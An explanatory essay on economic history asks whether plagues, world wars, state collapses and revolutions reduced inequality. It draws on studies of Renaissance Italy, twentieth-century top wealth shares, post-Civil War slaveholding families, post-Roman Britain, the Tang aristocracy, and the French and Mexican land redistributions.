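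Real wages in Milan did not rise after the plague of 1630, even though it killed about 46 percent of the city's people. Alfani and the economist Marco Percoco argue that the plague reduced the demand for labor as well as the supply. It killed skilled craftsmen, without whom workshops had less use for unskilled workers, and many of the businessmen who organized production. Northern European competitors, who had suffered less from plague, were taking over Italy's textile markets, and some rich Italians moved their money from manufacturing into land.

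In the land-labor model, this is a fall in productivity, A. If 40 percent of workers die and α is 0.5, a 23 percent fall in A would keep wages unchanged. Rents would then fall by 40 percent, because A changes rents and wages by the same proportion and so doesn't affect the ratio between them. Lower productivity can therefore explain why workers gained nothing, but not why landowners kept their advantage. The model leaves out the urban industries where the damage was worst, so this result doesn't refute the productivity explanation, but it does suggest that the protection of large estates was also important.

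### Redistribution to the poor and extermination of the poor

An epidemic can reduce poverty and inequality either because poor people gain property or better wages, or because so many of them die that they make up a smaller share of the population.

The Black Death seems to have killed rich and poor at similar rates. Studies of skeletons suggest that people in bad health were more likely to die, but this depended more on age than on wealth. From the fifteenth century, plague increasingly became a disease of the poor, who lived in crowded housing. In the English village of Eyam in 1665–66, 20.2 percent of the victims came from the wealthier houses that paid hearth tax. *Epidemiological analysis of the Eyam plague outbreak of 1665–1666* finds that their share would have been between 21 and 37 percent if wealth had made no difference. The worst outbreaks still killed many of the rich. In Genoa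 in 1656–57, plague killed 40 percent of the members of the city's two governing councils.

Official policy made things worse for the poor. Doctors noticed that more people died in poor districts and concluded that the poor spread the disease. Cities expelled beggars and confined other poor people in institutions where they easily became infected. Alfani and Murphy find no clear evidence that authorities meant to kill the poor, but some observers saw a benefit in their deaths. Antero Maria di San Bonaventura, a friar who helped fight the plague in Genoa, thought God used plague to limit the number of mouths to feed.

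In the Venetian Republic, the share of households without property fell from 3.9 percent in 1600 to 2.3 percent in 1650. Among households with property, the share owning less than a quarter of the median fell from 19.4 to 11.6 percent. Alfani thinks the missing poor families more likely died than moved up, since wages had not risen and the great estates were intact. This is compatible with the near absence of leveling in Venetian wealth, because enough extra deaths among the poor to produce the second fall would lower a Gini of 0.80 only to about 0.78.

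Inequality in Santa Maria Impruneta fell after the Black Death. Redistribution explains the fall better than the loss of poor households does, because wages later rose and there is evidence that the rich died too. The village had about 120 households before the plague and 82 in 1350. If the 38 missing households had all owned next to nothing, their disappearance alone would have lowered the village's Gini from 0.556 to 0.35, almost exactly the figure for 1350. That assumption is extreme, especially because the register already left out people with no taxable property.

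### Are pandemics levelers?

Alfani agrees with Scheidel that great catastrophes can reduce inequality, and that the Black Death did. But he objects that Scheidel and the economist Branko Milanovic explain how a pandemic can reduce inequality without noticing how few have done so. Besides the Black Death, he counts only Justinian's Plague and the epidemics in the Americas after 1492 as possible examples. He attributes this to the fact that a plague kills people but leaves property and law in place, whereas the world wars destroyed capital and the fall of Rome removed the institutions that protected the rich. Who benefits after a plague then depends on inheritance rules, labor law and taxes.

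This doesn't strictly contradict Scheidel's thesis, which allows for shocks that fail to reduce inequality, and Scheidel points to forced labor in Mexico. But it does mean that a high death toll is a poor guide to what will follow. Since labor doesn't become scarce without mass death, a low toll is a better guide. The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed perhaps 50 million people, about 3 percent of the world's roughly 1.8 billion. In the land-labor model with α at 0.5, losing 3 percent of the workforce would raise wages by about 1.5 percent.

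## When have wars reduced the fortunes of the rich?

The rich lost much of their share of income and wealth in the decades around the two world wars, and in Japan and most of Western Europe they have not regained it. Economists disagree about how much of this the wars caused. Earlier wars more often increased inequality. The American Civil War wiped out enormous fortunes, but the families who lost them recovered their standing among other Southerners within about a generation.

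### How far did top shares fall?

Piketty calculated the French figures below in *Income, Wage, and Wealth Inequality in France, 1901–98* (2007), and the economists Chiaki Moriguchi and Emmanuel Saez calculated the Japanese ones in *The Evolution of Income Concentration in Japan, 1886-2002* (2006). The Swedish economist Daniel Waldenström reports the other figures in *Wealth and History* (2021) and *Position Paper on Wealth inequality and inheritance taxation* (2025).

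| Country | Share of the richest 1% in | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Income | 19% (1900–10) | 7.8% (1990–98) |
| Japan | Income | About 20% (1938) | About 6% (1945) |
| Britain | Wealth | Nearly 70% (before 1914) | 20–30% (1970s) |
| Sweden | Wealth | 50–70% (around 1910) | 20–30% (1970s) |
| United States | Wealth | Over 40% (before 1914) | About 25% (mid-century) |

Sweden was neutral in both world wars, yet the share of wealth held by its richest people fell about as far as it did in Britain. In the United States, that share has since risen to between 35 and 40 percent.

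The French series has a figure for almost every year, so it shows when the income share of the rich fell. The richest 10 percent received almost 47 percent of all income in 1935 and only 29 or 30 percent in 1944–45. Nearly all the long-run decline was at the very top. Over the century, the share of the richest 0.01 percent fell by about four-fifths, while households between the 90th and 95th percentiles received about 11 percent of income throughout.

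In the 1950s the economist Simon Kuznets suggested that inequality gradually declines by itself in advanced economies as workers move into well-paid sectors. But in France, the entire decline in the top 1 percent's share of income took place between 1914 and 1945. The rich lost income from capital (dividends, interest and rents), while wage inequality hardly changed in the long run. Piketty calls the decline "mostly accidental." The Great Depression contributed too, alongside the wars. In the early 1930s the share of the top 1 percent fell while the households just below it gained.

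In Japan, the top 1 percent kept a very high share of income through half a century of rapid industrialization, then lost about two-thirds of that share in seven years. Wages at the top also fell, unlike in France.

### How did the world wars reduce fortunes?

Bombing is the most obvious way for a war to destroy a fortune. A study of northern England that Waldenström cites found that bombing in the Second World War lowered wealth inequality there. But bombing can't explain much about how the rich fared in Sweden or the United States, which saw little or no fighting at home.

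Inflation could ruin a family even if its property was undamaged. Suppose a French household lived on 10,000 francs a year in interest from bonds. If prices rose fivefold, the interest stayed the same but bought only what 2,000 francs had bought before. The borrower, often the government, gained what the household lost. Rent control reduced landlords' real income in a similar way. If a government froze rents while other prices tripled, a landlord's real income from rent fell by two-thirds.

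Investors also lost property abroad. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Piketty lists the Bolshevik Revolution of 1917 among the shocks that reduced capital's share of income, along with the wars, the Depression, and new taxes and regulations. The new Russian government refused to repay the tsars' foreign debts, and French savers held many of the bonds. Britain sold foreign investments to pay for war supplies.

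The rich might have recovered from all this by saving, but steep taxes made saving much harder. Imagine a fortune of 1 million francs that earns 5 percent a year, or 50,000 francs. If the family spends two-fifths of its income and saves the rest, the fortune grows by 3 percent a year and reaches about 2.4 million after 30 years. If the government takes 60 percent of the income and the family goes on spending 20,000 francs a year, it saves nothing, and after 30 years it still has 1 million. Piketty thinks this is probably why the largest French fortunes never fully recovered. His figures are for income before tax, so a high tax rate doesn't lower them directly. It does so over time by slowing the growth of fortunes. (It also gives the rich a reason to report less than they earn, which could exaggerate the fall.)

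These causes worked together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. In Japan, at least, their order is fairly clear. Moriguchi and Saez attribute the wartime collapse mainly to inflation and regulations that destroyed income from capital. Reforms under the postwar occupation then made the change difficult to reverse. They included land reform, progressive taxes, an end to the eldest son's right to the whole inheritance, and changes to how companies and trade unions worked. The leveling did not prevent growth. Output per person rose by 4.7 percent a year from 1948 to 2002, compared with 2.7 percent from 1886 to 1940.

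### Did mass conscription justify taxing the rich?

The top rate of federal income tax in the United States rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that governments could tax the rich so heavily because mass armies changed what people considered fair. They contrast this with the more common view that voting rights and working-class parties led to these taxes.

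In peacetime, people who want to tax the rich usually argue that a rich person will miss the money less, and opponents reply that the state should treat everyone equally. *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of the book *Taxing the Rich* in The New Rambler, describes both positions. War made a different argument possible, that the rich should pay more to compensate for a burden the state had placed on others. Young men with no property were risking their lives, while owners of capital stayed home and often profited from war orders. On this view, a state that could conscript labor could also conscript wealth.

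Scheve and Stasavage tested whether mass mobilization for war raised taxes on the rich by comparing countries that mobilized a large part of their population with countries that did not. Their work on the First World War covered eight countries, according to the Russell Sage Foundation. They found that taxes on the rich rose much more where governments had raised mass armies. The comparison was necessary because taxes might have been rising everywhere. If, for example, the top tax rate rose from 5 to 50 percent in the mobilized countries and from 5 to 20 percent in the others, the 15-point rise in the others would be an estimate of the rise without mobilization, and mobilization would account for the remaining 30 points. Scheve and Stasavage also studied inheritance taxes in 19 countries over two centuries. War again mattered more than electoral democracy, according to the political science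 site Good Authority.

The economist Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion about income tax, in research that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reported in 2015. She counted a war as a mass mobilization war if more than 2 percent of the population served in the military.

Such comparisons are better evidence that mass war raised taxes on the rich than that ideas about fairness caused the increase. The need for revenue could also explain it, since a government fighting for survival needs a great deal of money and the rich have more of it. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, objects that comparing national tax rates cannot isolate the mechanism. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, point out that the rich also have a reason to resist, because they expect the war to cost them part of their wealth. Using data on up to 18 countries, they argue that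 mass war raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to prevent it. If so, inflation and lost investments may have weakened the ability of the rich to fight new taxes as well as shrinking their fortunes.

The case for compensation became less persuasive as memories of the wars faded, according to a review of *Taxing the Rich* in EuropeNow. Scheve and Stasavage don't expect it to return, because warfare no longer needs mass armies, and if machines did the fighting, nobody would have a comparable claim on the rich.

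### Did homes and pensions matter more than war?

Waldenström agrees that wars and taxes reduced many large fortunes, but he thinks wealth became more equal mainly because ordinary people acquired property. He makes this case in his book *Richer and More Equal* (2024) and summarizes it in his position paper. Around 1900, 20 to 30 percent of households owned their homes, and by the late twentieth century the share was often 50 to 70 percent. Housing and pension funds made up about a quarter of private wealth in 1950 and make up about three-quarters today. He credits democracy, better schooling, labor rights and easier mortgages, which allowed workers to earn more and save.

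His strongest evidence is that wealth inequality followed much the same path in countries that stayed out of the world wars, such as Sweden and Spain. Spain is an awkward example because it had a devastating civil war from 1936 to 1939. Sweden is better, although Scheidel counts its leveling as an indirect effect of war. But the spread of property to ordinary Swedes can't explain the first part of the fall in Swedish wealth inequality. Roine and Waldenström (2009) found that from the First World War until about 1950, the richest 1 percent lost some of their share of wealth to high earners in the rest of the top 10 percent. The top 10 percent as a whole lost share to everyone else only after that.

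Waldenström also finds that the top share fell between 1910 and 1980 because the bottom 90 percent became richer, not because the top 1 percent became poorer. Suppose the richest 1 percent own 60 units of wealth and everyone else owns 40. Seventy years later the richest still own 60, but the others own 160. The top share has fallen from 60 to 27 percent, though the rich have lost nothing. However, fortunes usually grow when an economy does. If the wealth of the richest had also quadrupled, to 240 units, their share would still be 60 percent. A full explanation therefore also has to cover why the fortunes of the rich didn't grow, and wars, inflation and taxes could be the reason.

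Economists also disagree about how much wealth there was to destroy. Piketty and the economist Gabriel Zucman estimated that private wealth in Europe before 1914 was worth six to eight years of national income. Waldenström collects newer estimates of about five years. In the older British series, wealth falls by more than three years of national income between 1913 and 1920, but the series switches to a different source in 1920. The economist Jakob Madsen argues that most of this fall is an error caused by overestimating prewar wealth. The wars seem to have had a larger and more lasting effect in France and Germany than in Britain.

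Wartime destruction and the spread of wealth to ordinary people each explain some facts that the other can't. New homeowners and pension savers don't explain why top incomes in France and Japan collapsed within a decade, and wartime destruction doesn't explain why top wealth shares kept falling until the 1970s, though taxes might. The gains of ordinary people were also uneven. In France, most of what the richest 10 percent lost went to the next 40 percent, and the poorer half of the population has never held as much as a tenth of all wealth.

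The size of the American decline is also disputed. According to the historian Trevor Jackson, the economist Richard Sutch tried to reproduce Piketty's American wealth shares with different data. Sutch concluded that Piketty's way of joining sources had inflated the share of the top 10 percent from 1870 to 1970, and that Piketty's nineteenth-century figures for the top 1 percent depended on a single observation from before the Civil War. If the starting point is too high, the later fall looks larger than it was.

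### Why did most earlier wars not reduce inequality?

Most earlier wars only moved property from one elite to another, which could leave it more concentrated. If two kingdoms each have a lord who owns half the land, and one kingdom conquers the other, the victorious lord may end up with half the land in both.

War could also increase inequality in towns that nobody conquered. Schaff (2020), in *When 'the State Made War', what Happened to Economic Inequality?*, combined tax records from 72 German towns and villages with a list of 687 battles and sieges between 1400 and 1800. He found that wealth usually became more unequal in places more exposed to war. When fighting came near, a town had to pay for walls, weapons and guards even if no army attacked it. Nuremberg repeatedly reinforced its defenses, and work on its wall and moat required about 800 men. Altenburg, a town of some 600 households,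 strengthened its wall during a war it was not directly involved in. Towns raised much of the money through taxes that fell most heavily on the poor. They also borrowed, which benefited people rich enough to lend.

Wars raised inequality only modestly on average, but they were frequent. By Schaff's rough calculation, they might explain almost three-quarters of the rise in German inequality in the century before 1618.

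The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) reduced inequality in Germany, which had peaked just before it. Alfani, Gierok and Schaff, in *Poverty in Germany from the Black Death until the beginning of industrialization*, find that poverty declined as well. Schaff argues that every war both destroyed wealth and extracted money from the population. Ordinary wars raised inequality because the destruction was local and the extraction mattered more, but the Thirty Years' War was so long and devastating that destruction outweighed extraction. Inequality began to rise again around 1700, according to Alfani and colleagues.

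The plague of 1627–29 could also explain the fall in inequality in Germany. But plague in northern Italy in the same years barely reduced inequality, which suggests that the Thirty Years' War was important in Germany. The comparison isn't decisive, since German and Italian towns had different taxes and inheritance customs. The war also shows that a war can reduce inequality without mass mobilization. Mercenaries did much of the fighting, and no government compensated them by taxing the rich.

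### How did slaveholding families recover after the American Civil War?

In 1860, enslaved people made up about half of all wealth in the American South, though only 21 percent of white households owned any. Emancipation ended this form of property, and slaveholders outside Washington, D.C., received no compensation. A white Southern household at the 90th percentile of wealth had 14 times as much as the median one before the war and 10 times as much by 1870. These figures leave out Black Southerners, who gained their freedom but rarely any land. Proposals to break up the large estates had failed by 1866, and most white landowners kept their land.

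In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019) traced the slaveholders' families after emancipation. They linked about 200,000 white household heads from the 1860 census to the 1870 census, then followed sons to 1900 and grandsons to 1940. They compared households that were equally wealthy in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. A household that owned mostly land would lose much less from emancipation than an equally rich one that owned mostly people.

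In 1870, men who had owned 18 or more slaves had about 20 percent less wealth than men who had been equally rich before the Civil War but had owned only one. By 1900, there was no clear difference between their sons. By 1940, grandsons from families likely to have owned many slaves were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to have attended high school than grandsons of equally wealthy men, and they more often had white-collar jobs. The published version, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), makes slightly weaker claims, that the sons "almost entirely recovered" and that the grandsons had caught up.

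The evidence is less direct for the sons than for their fathers. The 1900 census did not record wealth, so Ager and colleagues estimated it from each man's occupation and where he lived. Two farmers in the same county would get the same figure even if one had inherited twice as much land. The study can therefore show that the sons regained their social position, but it could miss a remaining gap in their wealth.

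Ager and colleagues think the families most likely recovered through their connections. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry other slaveholders' daughters, often from families that had lost less in the war. Relatives and friends could then provide capital or a job. In North Carolina, planter and other farming families owned more than 60 percent of the mills in the new textile industry. The economists find other explanations less convincing. If the sons had relied on skills for managing plantation labor, they should have recovered less well in counties that grew little cotton, but they recovered there too. The families also didn't concentrate their inheritance on fewer children. The case for connections rests partly on ruling out these alternatives, and the economists acknowledge that they can't isolate the exact cause.

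Political power probably also helped Southern landowners, who lobbied for laws that gave them first claim on their tenants' crops and made it harder for freed people to leave for a better employer. The laws only partly worked, since many Black workers still moved and planters had to offer better terms than under slavery.

Slaveholding families regained their position only relative to other white Southerners. In 1870, even Southerners who had probably owned no slaves had at least 50 percent less wealth than Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. About a quarter of the Southern loss remained among the sons in 1900, and about a tenth among the grandsons in 1940. Ager and colleagues attribute this lasting gap to the South's weak agriculture and slow industrialization, not to the loss of slave wealth.

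## What happens to rich and poor when a state collapses?

When a state collapses, inequality usually falls because the rich lose income that only a working state could collect for them. Ordinary people may become poorer too, or they may gain because nobody taxes them any more. Historians disagree about which was more common.

### Why do the rich lose more?

In ancient states, taxes paid for officials' salaries and for rulers' gifts to their supporters. Courts and soldiers made tenants pay their rent. Safe roads and sea routes let a landowner draw income from estates hundreds of miles away and spend it on imported luxuries. If the tax collectors, judges and merchant ships all stopped coming, most of this income disappeared even though the fields were still there.

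Farmers then have less to pay, but they may also harvest less, because good tools are harder to buy or raiders make distant fields unsafe. Imagine 95 farming households and 5 elite households that live on what the farmers pay them. The state collapses, and the payment falls from 5 bushels of grain per farm to 1:

| | Before the collapse | After it, if harvests fall slightly | After it, if harvests fall a lot |
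|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest per farm | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Payment to the elite | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| What each farming household keeps | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| What each elite household receives | 95 | 19 | 19 |
| Gini | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Inequality almost disappears in both cases, but farmers end up with a fifth more grain in one and a fifth less in the other. Farmers gain only if their harvest falls by less than the 4 bushels they no longer hand over.

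*Equal by Catastrophe*, a review of Scheidel's book in *Inference*, suggests that if the herdsmen of Greece were equal after the Mycenaean kingdoms fell, they were equal in misery. Kemp's essay *The rewards of ruin* argues that collapses often left ordinary people better off.

### The end of the Mycenaean palaces

Around 1300 BCE, Greece had several small kingdoms, each run from a palace, such as those at Mycenae and Pylos. Clerks kept accounts on clay tablets in Linear B, a script for an early form of Greek. The tablets list land, sheep, taxes in goods, rations for textile workers and bronze for smiths. The palaces collected raw materials from their territories, gave them to workers who made cloth, weapons and perfumed oil, and traded some of the products abroad. Villagers probably grew most of their own food with little involvement from the palace.

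Around 1200 BCE, fires destroyed most of the palaces in Greece, and nobody restored the system they had run. Few people, if any, could write outside the palaces, so writing disappeared from most of Greece for about four centuries. People stopped building palaces, and rich families mostly stopped burying their dead with gold and weapons in grand stone tombs. This is what we would expect if the palace elites had lost their income. But some local leaders were still wealthy. At Lefkandi, on the island of Euboea, people buried a man and a woman around 950 BCE with gold and horses, at the site of a building nearly 50 meters long.

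The effect on everyone else is uncertain. Kemp cites estimates that Greece lost 40 to 60 percent of its population, but thinks they are probably exaggerated, since archaeologists can't easily tell whether people died or moved away. He also cites skeletons showing that Mycenaean kings averaged 172.5 centimeters and peasants 166.1, which suggests that the kings had eaten better as children. After the collapse, men's heights began to increase across the eastern Mediterranean, and women's heights, which had been rising slowly, rose faster, so survivors may have been better fed. But one study of 3,539 skeletons from the Near East found that this period was one of two in which violent injuries became more common.

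The crisis affected the whole eastern Mediterranean, but its results varied widely. *Resilience and Rebirth* (Cline, 2024) draws on a comparison of eight societies. The Assyrians and Babylonians were resilient. The Cypriots and Phoenicians changed their way of life and did well. The Hittite empire, in what is now Turkey, and the Mycenaean kingdoms collapsed almost completely, although a few small Hittite successor states survived and Greeks kept worshipping gods with the same names. Cline rejects the view that there was only a "transition," partly because the word plays down how much people suffered.

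According to a summary of an interview with Cline on Audioboom, the Phoenicians took over trade across the Mediterranean, while the Cypriots, who had long exported copper, became pioneers of ironworking. Cline advises societies to have backup systems for administration, trade and food production, to be able to manage if trading partners fail, and to innovate. He acknowledges that this is common sense, and it is hard to test, because any society that survived can be called resilient afterward. But the Mycenaean kingdoms do seem to have lacked backups. The same palace kept the accounts, supplied the workshops and organized much of the trade, so when it burned down, nothing was left to take over that work.

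### Britain, Italy and Gaul after Rome

The western Roman Empire broke up during the fifth century. It had taxed land to pay a large army, and paying and supplying that army had moved coins, grain and oil over long distances. The richest senators owned estates in several provinces and could lose the distant ones when those provinces became separate kingdoms. The new kings increasingly rewarded soldiers with land, so they needed less tax revenue. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a historian's series of essays on the fall of Rome, describes the new kingdoms as much weaker and less effective than the empire.

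Britain changed fastest. Roman rule ended around 410, and within a few decades the large potteries had closed, people had stopped using coins as money, and the towns and villas were in ruins. Builders no longer used brick or mortared stone. For more than two centuries, potters in most of Britain worked without a wheel. The villa owners disappeared as a class, and the leaders who followed them ruled small territories and lived in timber halls.

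In Italy the decline was slower. The Ostrogothic kings who ruled from 493 kept the Senate, the tax system and many Roman officials. The worst damage came after 535, when the eastern emperor Justinian began a war of almost twenty years to reconquer the peninsula. Justinian's Plague arrived during that war, and the Lombards invaded soon after. Imported tableware still reached Rome and some coastal towns in the seventh century, but new churches were mostly small, and many reused old columns and bricks. Rome's population fell from about a million to about 30,000. Kemp thinks many people left because the state had stopped handing out free grain.

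Gaul's landowners kept much more. Many served the Frankish kings or became bishops. In his will of 616, Bishop Bertram of Le Mans left estates scattered across much of Gaul. Mints still struck gold coins, and potters in the north still used the wheel and sold their wares over a wide area.

The historian Chris Wickham argues in *Framing the Early Middle Ages* (2005) that these differences arose because large-scale production and trade depended mainly on demand from rich landowners. Potteries stayed in business where landowners remained rich, as in northern Gaul, and closed where they became poor, as in Britain. If he is right, broken pots are indirect evidence of leveling, and it went much further in Britain than in Gaul.

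### Did ordinary people live worse after Rome?

Bryan Ward-Perkins argues in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that the poor as well as the rich lost material comforts when the western Roman Empire collapsed. Under Roman rule, even fairly poor households had well-made pots, and some farm buildings had tiled roofs. These comforts became rare in much of the West, and he judges that Britain's economy became simpler than it had been before the Romans came. Cattle had grown larger under the Romans and became smaller again afterwards, which suggests that farming also declined.

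Other historians emphasize continuity, but many of them are writing about subjects other than living conditions. Housing could get worse while people went on speaking Latin and attending church. ACOUP finds strong evidence for continuity in language, religion and literature, and more mixed evidence for cities and political institutions.

The more direct challenge to Ward-Perkins comes from human bones. Kemp reports that after the empire fell, skeletons across continental Europe became taller and had fewer decayed teeth and fewer bone lesions from disease or injury. He suggests that without a grain tax, people had more to eat and could raise more animals instead of growing grain for the state. Fewer of them lived in crowded cities, where disease spread easily. He also argues that accounts of collapse as a catastrophe came mainly from the elites who had lost the most. After Egypt's Old Kingdom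 fell, for example, ordinary people's tombs became more common and richer, although later royal scribes described the period as a disaster.

Taller skeletons are weaker evidence than they seem. Kemp also notes that people beyond the empire's borders were taller than Romans even when Rome was at its peak, so if some of them moved in, average height would have risen even if nobody's diet had improved. Plague and war also left more land for each survivor, which would have improved diets even if tax collection had continued. Kemp estimates that Roman rule made Italians 8 centimeters shorter than they would otherwise have been, but this assumes that an earlier rise in height would have continued for centuries.

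Ward-Perkins and Kemp could both be largely right. A family could eat more meat, though from smaller cattle, while having worse pots and a leaking roof. Whether that family was better off depends on how one weighs food, manufactured goods and safety.

The data on modern collapses are better. After Somalia's government fell in 1991, fighting increased, but according to Kemp almost every measure of the quality of life improved, including infant mortality and extreme poverty. The improvement was much greater than in Somalia's stable neighbors, so new medicines and foreign aid across the region can't fully explain it. However, the old government had been predatory, and people with a better government would have more to lose from its collapse.

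### What do house sizes show?

The GINI project's best house-size data on the Roman collapse come from Britain. Kohler and colleagues write that the departure of the legions led to dramatic declines in both living standards and inequality there. *Kuznets at -7000* (Kohler, Green and Ortman 2026) pools the houses from each archaeological period and also finds that average house size and the Gini coefficient fell sharply between the late Roman and early Saxon periods. On both measures, medieval Britain as a whole falls roughly between pre-Roman and Roman Britain.

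*Kuznets' tides* (Green, Feinman and colleagues 2025), another analysis of the project's data, doesn't show this decline. It divides British history into 250-year blocks, uses the known sites to estimate inequality in the places between them, and calculates how inequality changed. In the block centered on AD 475, inequality rises very slightly, and so does average house size. But that block runs from about 350 to 600, so it mixes the last decades of Roman rule with nearly two centuries after it. The estimates also draw on sites from earlier periods. A sudden fall around 410 could easily disappear in such an average.

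Both analyses include few sites from after the Romans left. Green and colleagues have 85 for the block centered on AD 225, but only 13 for the one centered on 475 and 7 for the one centered on 725. They warn that their samples are small and that many of the changes they measure are very slight. Roman Britain is also one of the regions where a site's figure may mix houses from different centuries. The house sizes are consistent with a large leveling in Britain, but the data are too sparse to measure it. The disappearance of the villas is stronger evidence of that leveling.

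### The destruction of the Tang aristocracy

An elite that loses its income may recover through its family connections, but the leading families of ninth-century China seem to have lost both. These clans had supplied the high officials of the Tang dynasty (618–907) and earlier dynasties. Tackett, in *The Destruction of the Medieval Chinese Aristocracy* (2014), argues that they held on to power until the 880s, much later than most historians had thought. His main evidence comes from thousands of epitaphs, biographies carved in stone and buried with the dead.

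Most of the powerful families lived in or between the two capitals, Chang'an and Luoyang, and married one another. In the ninth century, 79 percent of chief ministers and 85 percent of chief examiners had ties to this marriage network, according to Mazanec's (2015) review of the book. The state recruited some officials by examination, which might have let outsiders in, but candidates from the network knew the examiners and the officials who made appointments. A top official could also get posts for his sons and grandsons without any examination.

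Living so close together made the families vulnerable. The rebel Huang Chao took the capitals in 880, and three decades of extreme violence followed. Tackett argues that the killing wiped out much of the aristocracy and destroyed the network. Some survivors became officials under later rulers, but they never regained their dominance. The American slaveholders' families, by contrast, kept their connections.

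Tackett's evidence is weakest on the killing. Archaeologists have found 195 epitaphs from the two capitals for the 860s, 147 for the 870s and only 9 for the 880s. Mass death could explain the drop, but families may also have fled or become unable to afford a carved stone. Tackett has to rely on chronicles and poems for evidence of the violence. Mazanec notes this problem but still thinks Tackett is right.

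*Social mobility in the Tang Dynasty as the Imperial Examination rose* (Wen, Wang and Hout, 2024) dates the start of the decline more than two centuries earlier. The researchers collected 3,640 epitaphs of Tang men and tested what predicted the rank of the offices they reached. From about 650, descent from a prominent aristocratic branch mattered less and passing the examination mattered more. The father's rank made no difference among men who passed, though it continued to matter for those who didn't. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Wen and colleagues measured the value of an ancient bloodline, but Tackett's capital elite owed its position to recent officeholding and marriage, so a small circle of families could keep control even as pedigree lost value.

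Law & Liberty's *The Rich You Will Always Have With You* lists the Tang collapse among the state failures that Scheidel counts as leveling. The epitaphs are good evidence of elite turnover, but they record offices and ancestors instead of fortunes, so they can't show whether inequality fell. The clans' land may have gone to the followers of warlords.

### How long did the leveling last?

Western Europe took more than a thousand years after Rome fell to become as unequal as the empire had been, according to RANE's *The Price We Pay for Better Living* (2017), a column about Scheidel's book. The leveling after the Black Death was far shorter. One likely reason inequality took so long to return after Rome is that Roman senators had drawn income from much of the Mediterranean, and no later kingdom in the West was large enough to support such fortunes.

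New lords appeared much sooner. In Britain, some graves were again very rich by about 600. The best known is the early seventh-century ship burial at Sutton Hoo in eastern England, which held gold and silver from as far away as the eastern Mediterranean. Kings and their followers collected food from the farmers around them, and kings later gave land to churches and nobles, who collected food from the farmers on it. A farmer could have a lord again within six or seven generations of the Roman withdrawal, even though the richest people in Britain were still far poorer than a Roman senator.

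In Greece, recovery took a couple of hundred years, according to Science News' *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended*, while Cline gives four centuries for the revival of the wider Mediterranean trading network. The new rulers may have developed from minor officials of the old kingdoms. In the Linear B tablets, the king is called the *wanax*, and a *basileus* (in its older spelling) is a local official, sometimes in charge of a group of bronze smiths. Once the palaces were gone, these officials had no one above them, and by Homer's time *basileus* meant a lord or king.

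China had a new ruling elite within about eighty years. Local families who had attached themselves to regional warlords filled the positions the great clans had left. One of these families, the Zhao, founded the Song dynasty in 960. They came from Hebei, a northeastern region that the Tang court had controlled only in name.

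## Do revolutions remove elites or replace them?

The French, Mexican, Russian and Chinese revolutions each removed a ruling group, and each country had a new one within fifty years. Many families who lost their property eventually did well again, though usually without their old estates. In most of these countries, the new property rules outlasted the fall in inequality.

### Who lost property, and who received it?

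| Revolution | Property taken | Who lost it | Who received it | On top fifty years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1789 | About a tenth of the country's land | The Church, and nobles and others who had fled | Buyers at auction | Rich landowners, both noble and bourgeois |
| Mexico, 1910 | Nearly half of the cropland by 1940 | Owners of large estates | Villages, as *ejidos* | Ruling-party politicians and businessmen |
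| Russia, 1917 | All land, banks and large industry | Nobles, the Church and capitalists, later peasants too | Peasants, then collective farms and the state | Communist Party officials |
| China, 1949 | About 43 percent of farmland, later all of it, and industry | Landlords and rich peasants, later all private owners | Poorer peasants, then collectives and the state | Communist Party officials, with a new class of businessmen |

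France's revolutionary government took the Church's property in November 1789, mainly to pay the state's debts. From 1792 it also confiscated the land of émigrés who had fled the Revolution. *Un acontecimiento en el corazón de la revolución* (Bodinier 2007) estimates that 600,000 to 700,000 people bought some of this land, perhaps one household in ten. Half the buyers got less than a hectare (2.5 acres), while in most districts a few dozen buyers took most of the land.

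The method of sale favored people with money. Officials auctioned the estates in the main town of each district and at first sold most of them whole. Under the original rules, a buyer paid 12 percent within two weeks and the rest over twelve years, in paper money that was quickly losing its value. Someone who bought an estate for 10,000 livres still owed 8,800 after the deposit. If the currency then lost half its value, the debt was worth only 4,400 in real terms. But a buyer first had to raise the 1,200-livre deposit and outbid the neighbors. In 1793 the government ordered officials to divide émigré estates into small lots, but by then they had already sold the great Church estates.

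Who gained most depended partly on how close the land was to a town. In the Eure, a part of Normandy near Rouen and Paris, Bodinier found that the bourgeoisie did best. Peasants did better in the Ardèche, in the south, which had few towns.

The Church never got its land back. The nobles lost only about a tenth of theirs in the end, by Bodinier's estimate. Many had never left France, and others bought back their estates, directly or through relatives. In the district of Laval, nobles recovered 73 percent of the land the state had taken from them and sold. Some nobles had also bought Church land. In the 1820s the restored monarchy paid the émigrés compensation. By 1839 the richest landowners, both old nobles and bourgeois, dominated politics, and fewer than 1 percent of the French could vote. But the nobles no longer had feudal dues or tax privileges.

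In Mexico, the revolutionaries broke up the great estates more slowly. The constitution of 1917 allowed the government to take land from large owners and give it to villages, but most of the early transfers were small. President Lázaro Cárdenas distributed about 18 million hectares between 1934 and 1940, more than all his predecessors combined. A village that received land this way was called an *ejido*. Its members could farm their plots and leave them to an heir, but could not legally sell or mortgage them or, for most of the period, rent them out.

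These rules stopped the old landlords from buying the land back, but they also made peasants dependent on the government. Farmers couldn't use their land as security for a loan, so they had to turn to a state bank, and those who left to work in the city could lose their plots. The peasants' national organization was part of the ruling party, which held the presidency from 1929 to 2000. *Authoritarian Survival and Poverty Traps* (Albertus et al., 2016) found that governments distributed more land in election years and where rural unrest was more likely. The party had a reason to keep peasants waiting for land, or for the credit and water to farm it.

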